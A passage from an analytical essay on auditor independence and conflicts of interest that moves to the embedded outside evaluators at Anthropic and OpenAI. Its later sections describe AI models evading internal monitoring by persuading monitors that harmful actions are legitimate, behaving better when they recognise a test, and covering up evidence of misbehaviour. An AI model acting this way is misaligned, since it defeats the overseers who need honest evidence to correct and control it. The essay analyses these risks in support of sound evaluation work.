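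In a third experiment, some agents spent a few minutes getting to know the person they represented, while others never met theirs. The two groups did not differ significantly in bias. Working on somebody's behalf was apparently enough to bias the agents, even without friendship. But the experiment had only 56 agents, and a short chat is a poor substitute for years of acquaintance.

In 2000 the SEC, the American markets regulator, held hearings on whether selling consulting services biased auditors. According to the 2006 paper by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, commissioners looked for an email or memo showing that an auditor had knowingly distorted an audit opinion, and lobbyists pointed out that nobody had produced one. If the bias is unconscious, no such memo will exist. But the lack of a memo doesn't prove capture either, so an accuser has to rely on comparisons like those in the experiments.

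### Shared outlook and status

The legal scholar James Kwak describes "cultural capture," in which regulators adopt the views of people they identify with, admire for their status, or know socially. It requires neither a job offer nor a working relationship. For example, a bank supervisor who admired Wall Street's economists might come to share their confidence in complicated mortgage securities.

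Psychologists have found that people favour members of their own group even when the grouping is trivial. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues also cite research in which a superficial affiliation changed how people interpreted ambiguous information. These findings make Kwak's account plausible, but they do not show how much cultural capture affected any particular regulator, since people also come to share an outlook when one of them has good arguments. Researchers could test for cultural capture by giving regulators the same argument from a prestigious source and from an obscure one, and seeing whether they judged it differently.

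### Does disclosure help?

The usual response to a conflict of interest is to require the verifier to disclose it, so that readers can discount the report. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure protects the people receiving advice. Students guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students examined the jars closely and advised the guessers. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high.

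The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation of the same title reports that advisers without a conflict suggested an average of $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict $20.16, and those whose conflict was disclosed in bold type below their advice $24.16. Disclosure more than doubled the gap between what advisers recommended and what they privately thought the jar was worth, from $3.32 to over $7. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to offset this, and their guesses were less accurate than when the conflict was undisclosed.

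The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel less obliged to be fair once they have given a warning. Cain's dissertation also describes an experiment in which students saw a suggested answer before estimating figures such as the population of the United States. Warning them that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up, or down, did not significantly change how much it swayed them.

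Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) first replicated the harmful effect of disclosure with a task that involved counting dots on a grid. They then let advisers choose between a payment scheme with a conflict and one without. When the choice would stay secret, 63% chose the scheme with the conflict, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. On average, advisers overstated the number of dots by 62 without disclosure and by 8 with it. In a third experiment, letting advisers decide whether to disclose worked about as well as requiring it, provided that the person they advised could see when they had not disclosed.

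Other researchers have found that disclosure helps when listeners learn how earlier advice turned out or can punish bad advisers. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser had lied. A doctor or auditor who gives biased advice can usually defend it as a reasonable opinion, and may believe it. Cain co-wrote the original study and so has a stake in the argument, but the objection fits the evidence that agents believed their own biased valuations. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also found that mandatory disclosure could make matters worse when advisers had reputations to protect.

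*The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which disclosing a conflict of interest could reduce trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, because people felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. This probably matters more when advice is given in person, as when a patient faces a doctor, than when an investor reads a published report.

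Disclosure rules are most useful for discouraging ties that a verifier could avoid, such as a consulting contract. They help less in a small profession where everyone has worked with everyone else.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The SEC tried to protect auditors' independence through disclosure shortly before the Enron audit failure. By 1999, consulting and other non-audit services brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenue. In June 2000, the commission proposed to ban auditors from selling several of these services to companies they audited. The firms lobbied hard against the plan and members of Congress pressured the commission, which settled for requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors.

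The energy company Enron disclosed paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. In 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars, and filed for bankruptcy. Investors could see the conflict of interest, but they could not tell from the fees which figures in the accounts were false.

Staff also moved between Andersen and Enron, which created personal ties between the two companies. But unconscious bias cannot be the whole explanation. Andersen had an internal group of experts whose job was to hold its auditors to professional standards, and Moore, Tetlock and colleagues report that the firm's top managers overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. There was later a similar internal warning at S&P, from its surveillance team.

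The effect of the consulting fees is harder to judge, because the audit fee alone gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron as a client, and researchers disagree about whether consulting fees bias audits in general. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

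### The Sarbanes-Oxley remedies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act made a committee of independent directors, instead of the company's managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. It also introduced four other safeguards:

- **Limits on other services.** Auditors may not sell certain services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, to companies they audit. They may still do tax work if the directors' committee approves.
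- **Partner rotation.** The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years, but the accounting firm can stay.
- **A waiting period.** A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or a top finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.
- **Inspection.** A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them.

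Moore, Tetlock and colleagues thought the act improved the appearance of independence more than its substance. The evidence on familiarity somewhat supports partner rotation, since a new partner looks at the accounts afresh. But that partner still has to consider what the firm approved in earlier years, and admitting a mistake would embarrass colleagues. Rotating the whole firm would weaken this pressure, but the new firm would know less about the client. The waiting period covers only a few senior posts, so a junior auditor can still hope for an ordinary job with the client. The act also left the company paying for its own audit.

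### What the inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors choose most audits by risk and some at random, then review the auditor's work. A serious deficiency, which the board lists in Part I.A of its reports, means the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still be correct. The combined rates for the Big Four come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and, for 2025, its *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

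| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The fall in the deficiency rate since 2023 could mean that audits improved, inspectors became more lenient, or inspectors selected easier cases. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit industry's view, says firms are making meaningful progress. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) points out that improvement would normally slow as the rate approached zero, but it sped up in 2025.

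The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. That year, the board completed 28 enforcement actions against auditors before she left and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Some of this difference may reflect a rush to finish cases before her departure. A new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026 along with two new members. Ellis (2026), writing in Canadian Accountant, describes the board as having a reduced budget and facing deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration. In June, Logothetis outlined plans to revamp the inspection programme, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*.

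Inspectors still fault many audits. In 2025 they found serious deficiencies in about a third of the audits they inspected at BDO USA and Grant Thornton, the next two large firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they selected. The Big Four's improvement also began in the 2024 inspections, before the change of leadership.

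Results from other countries give more reason for doubt. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey by an international forum of audit regulators, which found that the share of inspected audits with at least one problem had risen since 2022. Something specific to the United States seems to have changed, but the survey cannot show whether it was the audits or the inspections. Having one outside team re-inspect a random sample of audits from 2023 and 2025 by the same standards would help settle the question.

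### Capture by the other side

A verifier can also come to serve a claimant's critics, business rivals or political opponents. A laboratory might depend on grants from a campaign group, or an inspector might hope for a job with a competitor. A government can push a public verifier to favour or oppose a claimant. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget, so an administration could press the PCAOB to be harsher on accounting firms if it is hostile to them, or more lenient if it favours deregulation.

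In experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, buyers' agents undervalued a company as readily as sellers' agents overvalued it, even when accuracy would have earned them more. These results suggest that bias against a claimant has the same psychology as bias in its favour, so most tests for one should also work for the other. Researchers can check whether a verifier judges one claimant more harshly than others with similar evidence, or whether inspectors were unusually severe towards a company before they joined its rival. They can also ask verifiers for their private opinions and reward accuracy.

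Later outcomes are less useful for detecting hostile capture than lenient capture. If a verifier wrongly approves a drug, patients may fall ill and somebody may trace the illness to the drug. If it wrongly rejects the drug, nobody sees how patients would have done with it. Bonds are an exception because investors can still buy those with poor ratings. If a rating agency is too harsh, its low-rated bonds will seldom default. Claimants have a reason to call any strict verifier hostile, so their complaints need the same comparative evidence as accusations of leniency.

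A relying party that cannot find a neutral verifier may do better with two that lean in opposite directions. In the second and third experiments, the average of the two sides' private valuations came within $0.3 million of the experts' figure. The average was this close because the biases happened to be about equally strong, which is unlikely when a wealthy company faces a small campaign group. A finding that both verifiers accept is more informative than their average, because they accepted it despite pressure from each side.

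## How claims about AI models are verified now

Apart from some government testing, outsiders see an AI developer's internal systems only on terms the developer has accepted. A contract sets out what an outside evaluator may see and publish, and the developer can decline to renew it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began hosting embedded evaluators, on quite different terms. These are outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its systems and staff.

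### What developers claim and what evaluators check

Anthropic's August risk report makes claims about four threats: misaligned models, models that automate research, models that help people build known chemical and biological weapons, and models that help people build new ones. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the ratings for misalignment and known weapons got worse, though neither rose above "low". The weapons rating worsened after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. The company kept its rating for automated research but sounded less sure of it, because its best tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

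Evaluators check claims about AI models in several ways, and METR has used most of them this year. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. In March a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's written arguments about risk.

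Each method suits a different claim. A test of a finished model can show that it can do something dangerous, and an attack on a monitoring system can show that the system has a vulnerability. Reviewing a document mostly tests the reasoning in it. An evaluator who reads that a model behaved well in training can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence presented, but cannot tell whether the company left out the worst examples.

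Until recently, most outside testing happened shortly before a model's public release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that this is too late. A company's own staff may use a model for months before the public can, and a misaligned model could do its worst damage in that period, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo gives the example of an attack earlier in 2026 by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually tested, so their tests could not have caught it.

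### Anthropic's agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that Gyges quotes that every leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, and said that Anthropic would start without waiting for its rivals. On October 15 the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work.

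According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. The main exceptions to their access are customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it withholds architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors, so a leak could be damaging, and because architecture seldom matters to a risk assessment. It can grant access when architecture does matter.

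METR can publish without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in agreed categories, such as confidential intellectual property, and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may then tell readers what access it had. The six METR employees with access to Anthropic's internal AI tools work under an enforceable contract and separately from the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports Anthropic's power to require redactions, and quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

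METR has the most generous of three sets of terms that Anthropic has drawn up for evaluators. Under the second, an evaluator sees less than METR does but has the same right to publish. Under the third, which is for narrow studies, an evaluator sees only what Anthropic chooses to show and needs its approval to publish. Anthropic's other partners are all at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights than METR.

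One of these partners is SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. In July it published a trial review of the equivalent part of the February report. It had received the unredacted text and 110 further pages, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. SecureBio agreed with the company's ratings, including its view that the risk from new kinds of weapon was low but with considerable uncertainty.

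Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic thinks the money for evaluation should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source of funding exists yet, so it is paying Accenture itself.

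Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients, so losing Anthropic's fees would hurt it much less than losing issuers' fees would hurt a rating agency. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and a report that frightened them away from Claude would hurt that business. A pooled fund would replace Anthropic's fees but would not remove this second financial interest.

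### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei on September 12 by promising to do the same. On November 16 the company announced its first agreements, with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on OpenAI's premises from early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI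 refused.

Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee if the normal route fails.

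OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce can say publicly if a removal affected its conclusions. The committee will receive the complete report, but Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because Apollo and others expect some of the worst risks to arise from internal use. The committee can act on a finding about these models, but customers, legislators and other researchers will not know about it unless OpenAI or the committee tells them.

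Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six from Apollo to spend four months at OpenAI. The team will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. It will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether anyone monitoring a model's reasoning would notice it. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent such behaviour. That experience should help Apollo find weak points, but Apollo may also have to judge methods it once helped to examine.

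*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot use what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that and explain how it limited the assessment. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights, since they let it describe the limits on its work even when it cannot describe the information behind them.

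METR's work at OpenAI is at an earlier stage. The two organisations intend to start with OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. METR would set its own priorities within that run and search the records for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed. The two have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator whose client might buy it has a reason to stay on good terms with that client, although Goodfire's refusal suggests that its owners value its independence from OpenAI.

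The table compares the arrangements in the six respects of independence. "Unclear" marks terms that the published accounts leave unsettled.

| Respect | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | Anthropic chose Accenture | OpenAI chose all four and approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Payment | METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models | Anthropic pays | Transluce takes no fee; Apollo's and Goodfire's terms unclear |
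| Judgement | METR does its own analysis but knows Anthropic's conclusions | Accenture also sells help with adopting AI | Apollo has worked with OpenAI on related methods |
| Control of evidence | Access like that of Anthropic's risk team, with a few exclusions | Less than METR's; details unclear | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Scope and publication | No veto, but Anthropic decides what falls into the categories it may redact | Weaker rights than METR's; details unclear | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
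| Personal ties | METR discloses strong social ties; waiting period between jobs unclear | Unclear | Rules on conflict disclosure and "cool off periods" |

OpenAI's protocols have a section on "cool off periods", presumably waiting periods for people who move between employers with a stake in the results. The study of credit analysts who inflated ratings of their future employers suggests that such a rule is worth having. The rule matters more for AI evaluators than for credit analysts, because an evaluator who spends four months inside a company also gets to know the people who could hire them.

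In either company's programme, access can be valuable to evaluators even if they are not paid. A nonprofit that hopes to study a company's unreleased models has a reason not to annoy the company, because it cannot get that access anywhere else. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to follow the pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

### The gap between promise and pilot

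NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's pilots fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the staff's internal messaging service. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

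OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking important safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and ask the company to confirm what they learn informally.

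Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators and welcomes OpenAI's decision to let them in voluntarily, but he says the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. He reports that OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling a different promise, made to the White House, without mentioning Altman's September commitment. On the narrower question of access, Transluce says its own pilot is "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access.

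An assessment based on narrow access can still be useful. Transluce, for example, could discover that an important test misses deception without reading anyone's messages. But narrow access cannot support broad reassurance. Apollo means to assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If it reports finding no attempts, readers would need to know how much of that use it had seen before giving the result weight.

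Conversations with employees are particularly hard to replace, because employees know which incidents worried them and which records are worth requesting. An outsider facing millions of transcripts has to guess. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control these conversations, because staff can pass on rumours as facts or reveal trade secrets. The rule about formal confirmation deals with rumours, but an employee who wants to report a manager privately would not be much reassured by an assessor who has to tell the company first.

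### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, five weeks before the pilots, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

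The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

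Outsiders have not seen the communications, so they cannot judge whether the researchers shared something they should have kept private. A company that gives evaluators access needs rules about what staff may tell them, and someone can break such a rule with good intentions. But the dismissals could affect evaluation even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who are unsure what they may share now have a strong reason to tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

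Written terms cannot show how much staff hold back from evaluators. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR like colleagues is encouraging, but a worker deciding whether to volunteer bad news will also consider what happened to the last person who did. Evaluators could get some idea by surveying staff anonymously about whether they had held anything back, and could publish the totals.

### METR's money, friends and role

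METR has become the most prominent evaluator, so its independence has come under the most scrutiny. It announced on August 14 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does not accept cash from AI developers for its services, but it does accept free tokens to use their models for research.

Gyges objects that tokens are the developers' main product and that METR's tokens are worth millions of dollars, while accepting that METR would never resell them. METR could presumably buy some of this access with its new funding. It could not buy early access to unreleased models, because companies do not sell that to the public, so for early access it depends more on the companies' permission than on money.

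Other objections concern where METR's donations come from. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is the best-known funder associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI risk as a priority. Gyges writes that the funder's main donors are investors in Anthropic. The funder's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

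METR seems to have mostly cut this tie. But Gyges notes that its recent funding includes $10 million from a Coefficient Giving-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He suspects that the donors always expected the money to reach METR, but admits that he cannot prove it. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it is about a seventh of the total. That is large enough to disclose prominently, but METR would probably survive without it.

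An evaluator's ties to effective altruism could bias it in either direction. Somebody who shares friends and donors with Anthropic's founders may find it easy to trust their intentions, while somebody who has spent years worrying about AI catastrophe may be too quick to see signs of one. A reader who suspects METR of being too trusting should give its warnings more weight than its reassurances, and a reader who suspects it of being too easily alarmed should do the opposite. Readers therefore cannot work out how to correct for the bias just from knowing that an evaluator belongs to the movement.

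METR has been open about its staff's friendships with employees of AI companies and the research centre they share, Constellation. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results. This would be cheap and would let METR answer part of the criticism with evidence. The firm could check who had lived with, dated or worked for whom, but it could not measure the more diffuse effect of belonging to the same small community.

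Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, of whom he believes only a few evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. He rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors because supervisors work for the government, have legal powers over the bank and can stay even if the bank wants them to leave, whereas Anthropic lets METR in voluntarily.

In 2024, METR clarified that it had not meant to claim to have audited any company, or to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability. It wanted to dispel the idea that it had official oversight of all the developers and would tell the public if anything worrying happened. It also said that companies' willingness to share access was a bigger obstacle than its own capacity. METR now has far more access, but a right to look and publish gives it no power to stop a company from releasing a model. Gyges is right about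 the comparison with bank supervisors, but his conclusion that METR therefore cannot be a meaningful check goes further than the comparison supports. Publishing unwelcome findings is one kind of check, and METR has done so several times.

### METR's October review as a test case

Anthropic's August report concluded that, as of July 15, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In their October 20 review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They did not trust the report's methods to detect a higher risk if there had been one.

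春夏冬 summarises the reviewers' objections to Anthropic's report. Anthropic had used a test of covert abilities to estimate whether a model could get around its internal monitoring. The reviewers thought the test left out important tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models had since done in real incidents. The report had also argued that severe misalignment was unlikely to appear only in particular situations and go unnoticed. Some of the incidents seemed to be examples of such misalignment, which cast doubt on the whole argument.

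The private version of the report included examples of worrying behaviour and how the monitoring had responded. After reading these, the reviewers thought that models were more likely to sabotage safety research, and that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker, than the public version suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted details, have people test the whole monitoring system by attacking it, and consider how an AI model might corrupt the company's decisions about safety.

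Given the different weight that approval and rejection carry, a reader should take these criticisms almost at face value. METR's agreement with Anthropic also deserves more weight than the usual discount would give it, because METR rejected much of Anthropic's reasoning and relied on the models' limited abilities, which it can partly test for itself. The disciple in Goldman's example adds nothing because he only repeats the guru. But if the models were safe mainly because they were weak, a reader cannot conclude that stronger models are safe too.

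The review fits a pattern. METR has agreed with the bottom line of a series of Anthropic's risk assessments while finding fault with the arguments:

- In October 2025, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without the tests revealing it, but considered this unlikely.
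- In May 2026, in the review of the survey argument, METR again agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. It published the original review alongside a later one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, and told readers to prefer the original.
- In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

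METR's reviews are what a careful evaluator would have written if the risk really was low and the company's arguments were weak. A friendly evaluator might have written roughly the same reviews if it felt free to criticise details but was reluctant to say that a company was putting the public in danger. The reviews show that METR will criticise a company's arguments, but not whether it would reject a false conclusion, because none of the conclusions it reviewed is known to have been false. The lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the conclusions were right.

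The October review shows little about the new arrangements, because METR had agreed to write it before they existed and saw only one document. METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic is a better guide because METR saw far more, though most of the evidence it found most informative stayed confidential. Deeper access makes an evaluator better informed. But when more of its findings rest on evidence the public cannot see, readers have to rely more on its honesty, and its ties to the company matter more.

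### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, from clues such as an artificial scenario or an instruction no real user would write. This ability is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. Anthropic lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its August report.

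Suppose that a safe model always passes a certain test, and that an unsafe model passes 20% of the time if it does not recognise the test and always if it does. A reader who starts from even odds and sees a pass should be 83% confident that the model is safe if unsafe models never recognise the test. That confidence should fall to about 63% if an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising the test, and to 52% if the chance is 90%. The figures are almost the same for a verifier that might be a rubber stamp, although the evaluator in this example has done nothing wrong.

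Repeating the test does not help much. If an unsafe model is as likely to recognise every test as to recognise none, ten passes in a row justify only 67% confidence that the model is safe. An evaluator that chose its own tests, funded itself and knew nobody at the company would face the same limit.

To keep its examiners from recognizing tests, the Houston laboratory slipped fake cases into their ordinary work. Evaluators can likewise try to make tests of a model look like real use, but examining real use, together with the training that produced the model, is more reliable. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it is treating the situation as a possible test. All of this requires access that only the developer can give, which is the best technical argument for embedding evaluators with the developer.

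Models may also tamper with the records that evaluators use. METR warned in October that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect the tools they use to observe models as carefully as their most important security systems. If a model could have altered its logs, an evaluator who relies on them has the same problem as the investigators at DigiNotar.

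### Too few evaluators without ties

Few people can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, and most of them learned how by working at or with an AI company, so the same organizations keep appearing as verifiers. METR has embedded six employees, about a sixth of its staff, at Anthropic and has two assessments planned at OpenAI. Apollo is assessing a company whose methods it has helped to study.

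An evaluator that works for several developers can compare them and withstand losing one of them, but it will also repeat its mistakes at each one. If METR is wrong about how to detect misalignment, its agreement with Anthropic and with OpenAI will not be two independent opinions. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators to have the same access as METR and to publish their own analyses. This would help if the evaluators were trained differently and did not read one another's drafts first.

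Evaluators who work for several companies are also attractive targets for people who want to steal secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reasonably ask for strict security in return for access, but that raises the cost of starting an evaluation group, which helps keep the number of groups small.

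Accenture's $1 billion could enlarge the pool of evaluators. A big consulting firm can train many people who have never shared an office or a social circle with AI researchers. But the firm would have commercial ties instead, and its new staff would need time to learn what METR's staff already know. Because evaluators are scarce, as specialists in rare diseases are, it makes sense to accept some with conflicts of interest for now, with those conflicts on record, and to train others who have none.

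### The deadline of December 31

On September 29, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

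It is unclear who would count as an auditor. Anthropic described the accord in October as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". METR would qualify under that wording, and Anthropic had already met the pledge. An auditor ordinarily checks a company against a set of criteria, as PwC was supposed to do at DigiNotar. But METR and Transluce mostly investigate open questions, and METR has said that it did not claim to be an auditor.

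The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline or replaced a strict auditor with a lenient one would break its promise but not the law. OpenAI's pilots will not be finished by December 31, because Transluce's six-week pilot runs into January and Apollo's four-month pilot runs into 2027. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on January 31, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors.

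## Who should verify claims about AI models

The six companies that agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 appear free to choose any auditors they like. Other proposals would limit them to government-licensed verifiers, or would let an industry fund, an insurer or the state choose. Some people also want legal protection for researchers who test models without permission. Each type of verifier is weak on at least one of the six aspects of independence, but they have different weaknesses and are well placed to check different claims.

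### Auditors that developers hire

Companies already show secrets under contract to financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI developers could do the same with specialist auditors, without relying on governments to have all the expertise. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would get more work if AI developers took this advice.

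The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an audit can prove. The costs and dates are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Typical time and access | What it can detect | What it would miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps in safety measures | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
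| 2: moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's internals, with logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Sloppiness; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | First half of 2026 |
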